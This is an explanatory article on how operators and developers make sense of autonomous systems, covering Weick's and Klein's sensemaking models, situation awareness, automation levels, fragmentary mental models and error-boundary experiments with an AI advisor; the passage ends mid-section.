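# Sensemaking in human-machine teaming: how operators and developers come to understand autonomous systems

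## What does it mean to make sense of an autonomous system?

Sensemaking is the effort to build and revise an account of a situation, usually after something unexpected has happened. Suppose a supervisor is watching twelve driverless forklifts in a cold store when one stops in an empty aisle, reverses four metres, waits, and sets off again by a longer route. No alarm sounds. The cause might be a dirty sensor, a patch of ice that the laser scanner detects but the camera misses, or the routing software that the vendor replaced the day before. Stopping the forklift would block the aisle and delay work by an hour, but letting it run could drive a pallet into a rack. The supervisor needs some explanation of the forklift's behaviour before choosing, and has perhaps a minute to find one.

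Researchers call this supervisor an operator, a person who uses or supervises a system where it is put to work. The developer who opens the truck's log the next day has much the same problem to solve, but with more time and data.

### Three accounts of sensemaking

The organisational theorist Karl Weick did the most to popularise the term "sensemaking". *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes how people turn their circumstances into a situation that they can put into words and use as a basis for action. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) describes the process as a cycle. People encounter a flux of events, form hunches about it, put the hunches into words and act on those words, and their actions then change the flux.

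In Weick's version, sensemaking is retrospective, because people can know what they have done only after they have done it. It also depends more on plausibility than on accuracy, so an account has to be good enough for people to carry on. Both features help explain how competent people go badly wrong. In April 1994, two F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, whose study of the shootdown Weick discusses, came to see the pilots less as having made a bad decision than as having misread what was in front of them, and admitted that he might have made the same mistake in their place.

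People also tend to favor the least disturbing explanation. If the forklifts have reversed for no visible reason before, without consequence, tonight's reversal will look normal. Weick connects this habit with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened after engineers had come to accept repeated anomalies as routine. He recommends believing and doubting an explanation at the same time. Wildland firefighters, for example, post lookouts and stay in communication based on their understanding of the fire, but they also mark escape routes and safety zones in case they are wrong.

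A second account, *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993), came out of office work at Xerox. It defines sensemaking as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer task-specific questions. In the main case, a team had to write one general training course covering 21 laser printers. The team drew up a template for describing a printer, tried to fill it in, and found facts that didn't fit or that two people would file differently. Russell and colleagues call these facts "residue". To deal with the residue, the team redesigned the template, which went through four versions before it separated components, functions and faults cleanly enough for a computer to group similar items across machines.

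In this account, the effort of sensemaking is the sum of the effort spent finding a representation, finding the data and encoding them, and the final task adds more. At Xerox, extracting and encoding the data took more than 75% of the time from the start of the project to the course outline. The team accepted this because a good template made all the later work take little effort. The designers estimated that, with a related tool for ordering topics, they tried about ten times as many sequences as in earlier courses.

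In 2006 Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, who study how experts think at work, offered a third definition of sensemaking. They described it as a motivated, continuous effort to understand the connections among people, places and events, in order to anticipate where things are heading and act effectively. In their data/frame model, people fit data into a frame, such as a story or a map, and also change the frame to fit the data.

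In the cold store, a researcher following Weick would study the shift handover, where staff agree on what the odd stop meant. One following the Xerox work would study the log file and how many hours a developer spends getting it into a usable form. One following Klein, Moon and Hoffman would ask what the supervisor expects the truck to do next. Focusing on expectations has a practical advantage for machines, because people can notice when a prediction turns out wrong, whereas a merely plausible story can go uncorrected for months. Weick and colleagues also wanted an account of sensemaking that was more oriented towards action and the future, so the contrast with Weick is easy to overstate.

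### Sensemaking and situation awareness

Pilots and control-room staff more often hear the term situation awareness, which comes from a theory by the engineer Mica Endsley. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates the theory's three levels with examples from the cockpit and the control room. Perception is picking up the elements of the situation, as when a pilot reads altitude and heading. Comprehension is combining them into a picture of what is happening. Projection is extending that picture into the near future. The forklift supervisor may have perfect perception, because position, speed and load are all on the screen, but still lack comprehension and so can only guess what will happen next.

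The usual distinction is that sensemaking is a process and situation awareness is a state. Endsley drew a similar line in 1995. In the passage that Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* quotes, she reserves "situation awareness" for a state of knowledge and calls the processes that produce it "situation assessment".

Some researchers then concluded that Endsley's theory describes only the product, and that sensemaking is needed to explain the process. In a 2015 review of these criticisms, Endsley compares her model with sensemaking and other newer models, and argues that her critics misunderstand it. She is right that the theory isn't limited to the product, since her 1995 text names the process and leaves room for it. Sensemaking research mostly adds detail about one difficult part of that process, when a person's existing account stops working and they have to revise or discard it.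 The two traditions also suit different measurements. Researchers can test situation awareness by freezing a simulator and asking a pilot for the aircraft's altitude, but to observe someone changing their mind, they have to follow that person through a whole incident.

### Automation, autonomy and the ten levels

No sharp line separates automation from autonomy. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy as a higher level of automation. An automated system depends on external control, while an autonomous one determines its own course and can adapt to unforeseen events. For example, a conveyor belt is automated, but a forklift that chooses among routes within limits set by people is autonomous.

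Definitions of autonomy often include the phrase "without human intervention", which hides those important limits. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) give the example of an airliner, which can fly most of a route unaided and in some cases land itself. Pilots still set the flight plan, decide whether an automatic landing is appropriate, and talk to air traffic control throughout.

The best-known attempt to define levels between manual and autonomous control is the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 7 the computer does the whole job and must tell the person afterwards what it did. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person.

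Much of the upper half of the scale concerns what the computer tells the operator. The computer does the whole job at levels 7, 8 and 9. At level 7 it always reports what it did, which gives the operator something to reason from, though too late to prevent the action. At level 8 it reports only when the operator asks, and at level 9 only when it selects the event as worth reporting. At level 10 the operator may not know that there was anything to explain.

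Engineers have complained that the scale gives no guidance on which level to choose. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the original report introduced the scale to counter the belief that a system is either automated or not, rather than to guide that choice. The scale also has a weakness as a description, because one machine can be at several levels at once. The forklift picks its own route (high on the scale) but needs someone's approval to enter the loading bay (level 5).

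### Studying the person and the machine together

Cognitive systems engineering took up such problems, and most research on how operators understand automation draws on it. In the field's founding paper, published in 1983 and again as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, Hollnagel and Woods objected that studies of people and machines dealt mainly with physical and physiological matters, such as reach, effort and the legibility of dials. They wanted to study the thinking that the work demands. They also broadened the object of study. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* defines a cognitive system as one that can modify its behaviour in the light of experience towards certain ends, which includes most living organisms and some machines. A supervisor and twelve forklifts can then count as one joint system, and a failure to understand may result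 from how they work together rather than from any one person's thinking.

The field's main method is cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation techniques for finding out what skilled people notice, infer and decide. One widely used version, the critical decision method, starts with an unusual real incident. The interviewer takes the expert through it several times, first to get the basic story, then to establish the timeline, and then to ask which cues mattered and what a novice might have missed. The technique recovers knowledge that no manual contains. But it relies on memory, so Weick's point about retrospect applies. An expert who knows how the incident ended will describe it as more orderly than it seemed at the time.

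### Why learned systems are harder to understand

Rule-based automation was never easy to follow. Johnson and Vera cite work from 1989 and 1990 on pilots who did not know the limits of their onboard systems. But somebody had written the rules down, so a patient engineer could find the one that caused a given action.

A learned system may have no such rule. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples, and no part of that set has to correspond to an instruction like "reverse if the floor is icy". If the forklift's obstacle detector works this way, the developer can replay the event and vary the input to see what changes the response. This experiment gives the developer a hypothesis about the cause, rather than the line of code they could have found in the older software.

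Updates make the system harder to understand. A programmer who edits a rule can list the edit in the release notes, but retraining may change many of the detector's parameters at once, so that a correction for shiny floors also alters how it responds to shrink-wrapped pallets. The vendor can publish better test scores without being able to list every behaviour that changed, and the supervisor can't be sure that what they learned from the old version still applies.

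Autonomous systems can also be hard to understand because of how they fail. Johnson and Vera write of "invisible incompetence" and give the example of image-recognition models that very small changes in the data can fool. People have trouble foreseeing such errors because of how they judge each other. When they see someone do a task well, they assume that person has the general competence that usually goes with it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Johnson and Vera quote, warns against assuming the same of machines.

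Driverless cars can have a good safety record overall and still keep making a mistake that few human drivers with such a record would keep making. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Yet in December 2025 the company recalled its software, after its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing.

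### The dispute over "teaming"

Human-machine teaming is work in which people and autonomous systems depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Whether "team" is the right word is still disputed.

Johnson and Vera argue that machines should be designed around interdependence, the relationships that people and machines use to manage their reliance on one another. They point out that a duet takes more work than a solo, even if the notes are identical, because each player has to follow and adjust to the other. A machine that works with people in this way should be observable, so its partners can see its state; predictable, so they can foresee its next actions; and directable, so they can influence what it does. Designers have to build in these properties from the start because early choices limit what anyone can do later.

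Their most persuasive evidence is a planning tool that NASA fielded in 2002 for the Mars Exploration Rovers. An engineer entered the day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, pressed a button marked "Plan All" and received an optimal schedule. The mission engineers called the tool "the blender" because it rearranged everything, and they could hardly check or modify the result. They asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction watched them work and concluded that pinning would not fix the underlying problem. The specialists and the AI team instead changed the algorithm to move the engineers' own placements as little as possible while still optimising the whole schedule. Planning became much faster than the mission had expected, and later missions adopted the tool.

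Some of their other evidence is now out of date. In 2019 they pointed out that Tesla's driver-assistance cars had been on sale for years while Google's fully driverless cars had not reached the market. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. However, its cars can request guidance from remote staff in confusing situations, so they still depend on people.

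*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review, argues that human teams are a misleading model for human-machine teams. Human teammates recognise each other as persons and can be hurt by each other's failures, whereas a machine has nothing to lose. When engineers borrow terms such as trust and autonomy from human life, they tend to reduce them to something measurable, so that vulnerability, for example, becomes "risk". Designs also pick up surface human features, such as a voice or eye contact, which lead people to expect abilities that the machine lacks.

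The review argues that designers should consider the social side of interaction, because people respond socially to machines whatever the engineers intend. It cites an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system, and treated that partner as either a teammate or a tool. Participants in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and sent them equally to people and machines, but they sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to other people. The review takes the experiment as a sign that the interaction is fundamentally social, though the results could equally show that people reserve part of their teamwork for partners who can appreciate it.

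The two sides are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Johnson and Vera say that machine intelligence differs from human intelligence and is not converging on it, and none of their three properties requires a machine to be a person. The rover planner would have improved just as much if it had been called a tool. The two sides disagree mainly about how the word "teammate" affects the people who hear it. A human colleague who hit a patch of ice would radio a warning, so a supervisor who thinks of the forklift as a colleague may take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. But the forklift will send a warning only if a developer has provided for one.

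## How do people form an understanding, and what makes them revise it?

A supervisor who takes a forklift's silence as a sign that all is well is relying on an assumption about forklifts. The data/frame model is a theory of where people get such assumptions, how these affect what they notice, and how they give them up. Gary Klein and his colleagues built it from studies of soldiers, nurses and firefighters, among others, and it is now the leading account of sensemaking among researchers who study how experts make decisions in real settings.

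### Data and frames

A frame is a structure, such as a story, map, script or plan, that a person uses to interpret a situation. Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, give the example of eating in a restaurant. People who know the script expect to wait for a table, order drinks and then order food, so they would notice at once if the bill came first.

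*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), the report of a three-year project for the US Army, defines sensemaking as fitting data and a frame to each other. Data are the details that a person picks out of everything going on. Someone new to a situation starts from at most three or four striking details, called anchors, which bring a frame to mind. The person then uses the frame to decide what else to look for, what to ignore and what each new detail means. The new details may in turn change the frame.

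What counts as data depends on who is looking. In *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Attfield, Fields and Baber retell an example from Klein's group in which three people look at the same burning house. The fire commander watches how intense the fire is, because the crew's safety depends on it. An arson investigator studies the colour of the smoke for signs of an accelerant. An insurance agent looks at which parts of the house the owners might still save.

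This differs from the account in some military manuals, where data become information, information becomes knowledge, and knowledge becomes understanding. Hutton (2019), in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise*, criticizes the advice that analysts should "connect the dots" on the same grounds, because nobody knows before the event which details will matter. This matters when designing control screens, since an extra sensor reading is little help to an operator whose current frame makes it look irrelevant.

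Hutton also notes that the researchers designed the model for the moments after a surprise, not for routine monitoring when events go as expected. Sensemaking stops when the data and the frame agree, which can happen even when the frame is wrong.

### The six activities

The model divides sensemaking into six activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing frames, seeking a frame and reframing.

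An operator at a refinery sends a drone round the storage tanks every morning to photograph valves and pipe joints. One day the drone reaches the north-east corner, hovers, and flies home without finishing its loop. The corner is exposed, and the windsock is straight out. Using these two facts as anchors, the operator settles on a familiar explanation, that the drone met a gust above its limit and turned back.

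The same thing happens on Wednesday and Thursday, and the operator *elaborates* the frame. The records show high wind on all three mornings, and the operator infers that the gap between two tanks must funnel it. The explanation is now more detailed, but the operator has not tested any of it.

On Friday the air is still, but the drone turns back at the same corner. The operator had blamed gusts and expected the drone to complete its flight without them, so they begin to *question* the frame. The frame may be wrong, the situation may have changed, or the data may be faulty.

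At first the operator *preserves* the frame, reasoning that the wind gauge sits on the control-room roof, 400 metres away, and may miss gusts between the tanks. This could well be true, and it is often sensible to keep a good explanation despite one odd reading.

Saturday is calm too, and the drone turns back again. The operator now *compares* frames. A weak battery would also send the drone home, and so would steam from a nearby vent if it confused the distance sensor. With a weak battery, the drone should turn back after a certain flying time, wherever it is, while steam should matter only when the vent is open. The operator fits a fresh battery, waits until the vent is shut and flies the loop in the opposite direction. The drone still stops at the same line, this time from the other side.

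None of the candidates explains that, so the operator *seeks* a new frame by looking for new anchors. One is the sharp line, which neither wind nor steam would produce, and another is the date of the first failure. The maintenance log shows that a contractor loaded a new site map onto the drone on Monday evening, which has a no-fly area covering the corner.

The operator can then *reframe*. The operator now sees the windy mornings as a coincidence, and treats a small detour near the pump house, noticed but ignored on Tuesday, as evidence, because the contractor moved a boundary there too. The operator's goal also changes, from waiting for better weather to finding out whether the contractor drew the no-fly area by mistake or for a reason.

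Real episodes of sensemaking rarely include all six activities, and many go no further than elaboration. The model sets no fixed order for the activities. In interviews, nurses in neonatal intensive care described comparison. They would build the case that a baby was doing well alongside the case that it was developing an infection, until one was clearly stronger.

### Knowledge shields and fixation

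Sieck and colleagues use the term "knowledge shield" for an argument that explains away data that don't fit a person's understanding. The drone operator's remark about the distant wind gauge is an example. Such arguments take some expertise to produce, since someone who knew nothing about wind gauges could not have made that remark.

Phillips and Battaglia describe a trainee pilot in Ohio who discounted several signs that he was off course during one flight. His directional gyroscope was off by about 20 degrees, so he drifted steadily east while his instruments showed him on course. The first town looked larger than it did on his map, and he supposed that it had grown. The runway at the first airport was 20 or 30 degrees off, which didn't bother him. About half an hour into the flight, another runway was more than 45 degrees off. He wondered whether he was lost, but the instruments seemed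 to be working, so he carried on. Then he noticed trees where his map showed flat ground, which he knew people in Ohio farm. He accepted that he was 30 to 40 miles off course only when he reached the Ohio River, with its distinctive bends and factory smokestacks.

Each of his excuses was reasonable on its own, but he never considered them together. He also had a strong reason to keep his frame, because it matched the output of a normally reliable machine.

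Fixation is the longer-lasting failure, in which a person stops considering alternatives or keeps a frame they should drop. One mistake then leads to the next, as when a lost driver misidentifies a landmark and uses it to identify another. Phillips and Battaglia cite a 1984 experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, who gave physicians cases in which the textbook reading of one test result was wrong for that patient. The more experienced doctors saw what the patient's history implied and reached the right diagnosis, while the less experienced ones kept to the textbook reading.

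### When people give up a story

The 2007 report lists many ways people keep a frame, but gives no rule for when they will abandon it. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, by Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), proposes one. It treats an explanation as a chain of states, each leading to the next. A person imagines each step and judges whether the known causes would be enough to produce it. If they seem insufficient, the person feels a strain and tries to relieve it by gathering more information, doubting the data, making an assumption or adding to the explanation. If the explanation is wrong, anomalies keep appearing and take more and more effort to explain away. Eventually the person loses faith in the explanation and looks for another, or returns to one they had dismissed.

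The strain of explaining away conflicting data depends on what a person finds easy to imagine, so it can also lead them to the wrong story. In 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes had to judge whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane preparing to attack. Neither account fit all the data. He found the inconsistencies in the airliner story harder to explain away, so he rejected it, and the ship shot down an Iranian passenger jet.

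Klein and colleagues also work through the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which 228 people died. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, along with the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. In their account, the pilot at the controls believed that this aircraft could not stall, and kept climbing. A stall warning sounded but then stopped when the danger was worst, because the software suppressed it at very low speeds. When another pilot correctly lowered the nose, the aircraft sped up enough for the warning to start again. This pattern made it very hard for the crew to find the true explanation. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that other accounts put more weight on inadequate training.

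The evidence for this later model is thin. Klein, working alone, read 23 published accounts, chosen partly for their detail, and tried to imagine himself in the position of the person looking for an explanation. He already knew how each incident had ended. The paper suggests tests that could count against the model. For example, people should abruptly stop trying to repair a story when the pieces seem to fit together, rather than stopping gradually.

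### Fragmentary mental models

People build frames from what they already know. In most of the incidents Sieck and colleagues examined, people used small pieces of knowledge, such as a local link between cause and effect, a rule of thumb or a familiar pattern of cues. Sieck and colleagues call these pieces fragmentary mental models, and propose that people put them together on the spot into a "just-in-time" model of the situation. They think it unrealistic to suppose that an expert has a complete mental model of a complex, open system, meaning an internal representation of how the whole system works.

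The lost pilot's belief that people farm the flat land in Ohio is one such fragment. The drone operator has fragments about wind, batteries and steam, but none about how the drone uses its map, so they think of the map last. If the theory is right, it also makes mental models harder to measure, because an interviewer who asks for a person's whole model may get one the person put together for the interview.

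Phillips and Battaglia report some support from a training experiment with ten Marine second lieutenants. Each led a simulated platoon through a set of ambushes while an expert tactician coached them. Every scenario had its own trap, such as an enemy force larger than expected or an attack from the side. In a pilot study, students who had faced one trap were no better at anticipating the next, even though the terrain, players and mission stayed the same. In the main study, the lieutenants did significantly better on a new scenario when they had trained on the same kind of trap. This fits the idea that they acquired fragments rather than a general skill, but it also fits any theory in which people learn mainly what they practise.

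### The Army experiments

Much of the evidence for the data/frame model comes from US Army specialists in information operations, the work of influencing what people in an area believe and do. In the first year of the research, six experts and six novices read situation reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia. The officers read the 11 to 17 reports in each scenario one at a time, commenting as they went. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which refugees then carried to a second camp. The researchers mixed in messages unrelated to the main events.

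Experts and novices both looked for connections everywhere, even among the irrelevant messages, and used the same kinds of causal inference. The experts found more connections and were more likely to doubt the quality of a report and to think about how they might influence events. The novices tended to take reports at face value and sometimes dismissed important ones as noise.

In the third year, the researchers returned to this material to analyse the statements of 11 officers, five of them experts. They split the transcripts into single ideas, and two people who did not know the hypotheses sorted these into categories. Elaboration made up 64% of the experts' sensemaking statements and 61% of the novices'. Questioning made up 32% of the experts' statements and 37% of the novices', and comparison made up 5% and 2%. The differences between the two groups were not significant.

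The experts seemed to work out what was going on before they proposed any action, whereas the novices moved back and forth between the two. Sieck and colleagues describe this as the most striking difference between the groups, but its p-value was about 0.10. This means that a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if experts and novices did not really differ, and researchers usually require less than one in twenty. Experts also hedged less and devoted a larger share of their statements to decisions, but these differences missed the threshold too.

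The team then ran two new scenarios with 60 people. Twenty were members of the public from around Dayton, Ohio, with no military background. Another 23 were novices who had nearly finished training in information operations but had not yet used it in the field, and 17 had field experience. Colleagues named four of the 17 as experts, though several participants, including some of those four, said information operations was too new to have experts.

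The first scenario concerned an Afghan governor who supported the new government but had met more than once with adversaries of the United States. He had also left town for two or three weeks, and he gave a roundabout answer when an officer asked about the meetings. In the real case behind the scenario, the governor was trying to build good relations with every faction in the area. The officer who described the case to the researchers had taken about two months to reach that conclusion.

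Participants with field experience considered more explanations than the novices did (an average of 1.41 against 0.78). The public fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. Only 17% of the novices considered that the governor might be pro-American, compared with 50% of the public and 47% of the field group, so training without experience may have narrowed the novices' view. Mentions of Afghan culture rose with experience, from 5% of the public to 22% of the novices and 53% of the field group. The field group was also more likely than the public to question the evidence against the governor (77% against 45%), though the difference just missed significance. But very few people in any group considered the explanation closest to the truth, that the governor was being pragmatic.

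The bus scenario tested more directly how people respond to an anomaly. It drew on an experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who asked people to use a simulated laboratory to work out how genes control one another. When the results contradicted their initial hypothesis, some people kept looking for evidence to support it, and none of them found the real mechanism. Those who set out to explain the odd results usually found it.

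In the scenario, American troops in Kosovo had been escorting Serb college students to class, with one armoured vehicle ahead of the bus and another behind. To save money, the commander cut the escort to one vehicle and then to none, leaving a lightly armed guard on board. Daily ridership fell from 60–80 to 50–60, and then to 10. Most participants (73%) recognised this drop as the main problem, but far fewer asked the questions that would have helped explain it.

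| Group | People | Asked why students had stopped riding | Asked whether someone else was deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20 | 10% | 5% |
| Novices | 23 | 4% | 9% |
| Field experience, not named as experts | 13 | 23% | 23% |
| Named experts | 4 | 50% | 50% |

The 50% figure for experts represents two people. Of all 17 people with field experience, five asked why the students had stopped, compared with three of the other 43. That difference is significant (p = 0.02), but it would not have been if one fewer officer had asked.

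Only three of the 60 participants guessed that the students had stopped riding because of their families, and field experience made no difference. In the real incident, the students first told the troops that they had stopped because of the lack of security. The commander wasn't satisfied and sent the interviewers back to find out why the students felt unsafe. This time they said their mothers wouldn't let them go. The Americans had assumed that college students make such decisions for themselves, and their cultural adviser, who was Serb by birth, had not foreseen the problem either. After troops visited about 80 homes, the number of riders rose to between 20 and 30 a day.

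### What experts do differently

The studies suggest that experts and novices reason in much the same way. Both elaborate far more than they compare. But experts have more fragments to work with, and more accurate ones, so their elaborations and doubts are better aimed. The useful questions in the bus scenario were simple ones, such as "Who decides?" Asking that takes no technical skill, but people are more likely to ask it if they have seen cases where the person in front of them was not the one deciding.

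In the governor scenario, the field group began more confident than the public, averaging 71% against 53%. The researchers had thought that experts might instead hold their views loosely to guard against settling too early. Yet the field group was also more likely to recommend suspending judgement (59% against 30%), which may mean that experts can be confident about the general picture and still want one more fact. The two coders at first agreed on only 56% of cases when deciding who had recommended suspending judgement.

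Experts are also more willing to act to get that fact. Phillips and Battaglia mention the commander of a warship with the Aegis combat system who could not tell whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. He locked his weapon sights on it, and its pilot turned around and flew off. The drone operator who flies the loop backwards uses the same tactic at much lower risk.

The main gap in this evidence is that all the scenarios were about people. A governor has motives and can explain them, while an operator usually has to infer a machine's behaviour from logs and tests. "Who decides?" is still a useful question about a machine, since the contractor's map was somebody's decision. But the Army experiments do not show whether experienced operators of machines are more likely to ask it.

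### Objections to the model

The idea of a frame is so broad, covering stories, maps, plans and mental models, that it is hard to say what would not count as one. Attfield and colleagues add that the concept mixes general beliefs with specific ones. The drone operator believes that drones turn back in strong wind, and also that this drone turned back on Tuesday because of wind. The calm Friday counts against the explanation of this drone's behavior but not against the general belief. They suggest calling the general belief a generic frame and its application to a particular case an instantiated frame. They also note that complex cases involve several frames at once. For example, lawyers investigating a company used background knowledge about long-term contracts and about individual meetings in restaurants to build a single chronology.

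The model is also hard to refute because it covers either response to an anomaly. An operator who changes their mind is reframing, and one who doesn't is preserving the frame. Sieck and colleagues hoped to sort the officers' statements into all six activities, but the data didn't support such fine distinctions, so they settled for three. They still concluded that the six were necessary and sufficient to cover the sensemaking they had seen. Hutton, who is sympathetic to the model, writes that there have been "limited validations" since the original work.

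Some of its claims are easier to test. Evidence that experts reason by different methods from novices, or that practice on one kind of problem makes people better at sensemaking in general, would count against the theory. The existing studies found neither, but they were small, and finding no difference among 11 officers is weak evidence that none exists. For now the model is more useful for describing an episode and spotting where it went wrong than for predicting what a given operator will do.

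### Sensemaking across people and tools

Another criticism is that the data/frame model places sensemaking inside one person's head. Attfield and colleagues think that people often make sense of things together, using tools that do part of the work. These researchers extend the model to whole groups and their equipment rather than reject it.

Attfield and colleagues' main example is a British military training exercise in signals intelligence. Radio operators intercepted messages, a direction finder worked out where the messages came from, and an analyst tried to identify the enemy units that had sent them. The analyst had a printed table of radio types and their frequencies. When a report came in, the analyst crossed out every radio that could not have sent the message. Attfield and colleagues regard the table as a set of generic frames on paper, compiled long before by other people. The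 crossing-out was part of the reasoning, and it left a record that anyone in the room could check. If a frequency had matched no row, the anomaly would have been obvious. The analyst's conclusions then went to a supervisor, who told the radio operators what to listen for next, so the group's frame affected what data it collected.

Crime scene examination shows how a group can protect itself against fixation. The officer who collects fingerprints and fibres tries not to speculate about who committed the crime, because a theory at that stage could bias what they collect. Other people interpret the material later. A refinery manager could similarly have a technician record the time, position and battery level of every turn-back before anyone writes down a cause.

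On this view, the drone operator had difficulty partly because the relevant knowledge was split between two people. The contractor knew about the new map and the operator knew about the failed flights, but no one connected the two facts until the operator opened the maintenance log.

AI systems can now supply interpretations as well as data, which complicates how people form an understanding. In 2007, Sieck and colleagues warned that analysis software could not pass understanding directly to analysts, who would always need their own frames to make sense of its output. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a newer problem for teams. When a colleague passes on a conclusion that an AI system helped produce, the others may be unable to tell how it was reached or how carefully a person checked it. People's goals can also shift. *Intentmaking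 and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AI agents for mathematical discovery, found that users had to keep updating their understanding of the system and refining the problem they had given it.

Suppose the drone's software had written "returned: high wind" in the flight log. The operator would have had the gust explanation before looking at the windsock, and would have needed to know whether the software had measured the wind or inferred it because the drone turned back.

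## What does a person's mental model of a machine contain, and how is it measured?

The refinery's drone operator knew what the drone photographed each morning and roughly how much wind it could withstand, but did not know that a contractor could change its route by loading a new map. Listing what the operator knows and doesn't know begins to describe their mental model, which they use to explain the drone's behaviour and predict what it will do next.

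Gary Klein and his colleagues Joseph Borders and Ron Besuijen first defined a mental model as a person's understanding of how something works. A field study of eight panel operators, who run petrochemical plants from a control room, led them to revise that definition. Borders's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* lists the four parts of the revised definition: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds and confusions. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide the training company ShadowBox wrote for its clients, arranges these parts in a two-by-two table, with rows for the system and its user and columns for capabilities and limitations.

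### The matrix for a speech translator

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studies people using Whisper, a widely used program that can translate recorded speech into English text. The study gives enough detail to fill in the matrix for someone who relies on Whisper to follow spoken French.

| | Capabilities | Limitations |
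|---|---|---|
| **System** | *How it works:* it converts French audio into English text, and can also produce a French transcript | *How it fails:* on rare words and names, on noise and similar-sounding words, and more often on sport than on science; some sentences come out incomplete or unnatural |
| **User** | *How to make it work:* check the English against the French transcript, and pay for a human translation only of the sentence that matters | *How the user gets confused:* missing an error because the English reads well, or relying on software that highlights errors instead of learning to spot them |

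A manual usually covers the top-left cell and some of the bottom-left. The bottom-right cell is the hardest to fill by asking users, because people who are confused about a machine rarely realize they are. Trainers and experienced colleagues can describe the confusion better because they have seen it in others.

Knowing how a system works doesn't guarantee knowing when it will fail. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote job application letters with an AI writing assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read a description of what the assistant does, and others had read how it works. Those who had read how it works understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

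The matrix is an interview guide rather than a tested theory, and it is based on work with eight people in one industry. It doesn't require anyone to have a complete model, so it fits the view that people mostly have fragments of one. An operator might know two facts that belong in one cell and nothing that belongs in another.

### The error boundary

The part of a mental model that covers how a system fails is best suited to experiments, because researchers can compare a person's expectations with a record of the system's mistakes. The error boundary separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) expresses it as a function *f*, which is true if the system's output *h(x)* for an input *x* is correct and false if it isn't.

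The user's mental model is a second function, *m*, which is true for the cases in which the user expects the system to be right. It uses only the features that the user can see, which may differ from those the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking their medicine when the hospital record doesn't show this, while the software uses trends in test results that the doctor hasn't looked at. The user accepts a mistake when *m* is true and *f* is false, and rejects good advice when *m* is false and *f* is true.

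Bansal and colleagues used a game set on an assembly line to study how people learn error boundaries. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged which objects in a series were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer for each one, and the worker could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred.

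Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else, and one worker's record shows how they learned this. After a costly mistake, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override those too, and made one more mistake on a small red circle. The worker treated all small circles alike, whatever their colour, only after that. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

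Workers learned simple error boundaries more easily. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also tended to earn less when they could see more features, because they had more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In versions of the game where Marvin was wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects in the problem group and made no mistakes outside it, the share of workers who chose the best action rose towards 100% over the rounds. The share stayed close to 50% in a version where Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of those outside it.

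The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin made mistakes both inside and outside the problem group, accepting its advice outside the group earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it made no mistakes there. A worker who ignored the advice and computed every answer therefore gave up little money. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

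### Why a more accurate update can hurt the team

A developer may change which cases a system gets wrong after a user has learned to recognize them. Bansal and colleagues showed in earlier experiments that an update can raise a system's accuracy and still lower the joint performance of the person and the system.

The payoffs in Marvin's game show how this can happen. Suppose the old version is wrong about 20 objects in every 100, all of them small circles. A worker who knows this computes those 20, accepts the other 80 and earns 320 cents. The new version is wrong about only 10 objects, but they are large squares. The worker still computes the small circles, which is now unnecessary, and accepts all the large squares. The 70 correct recommendations the worker accepts earn 280 cents and the 10 wrong ones lose 160, leaving 120 cents. The worker's earnings fall by more than half even though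 Marvin's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

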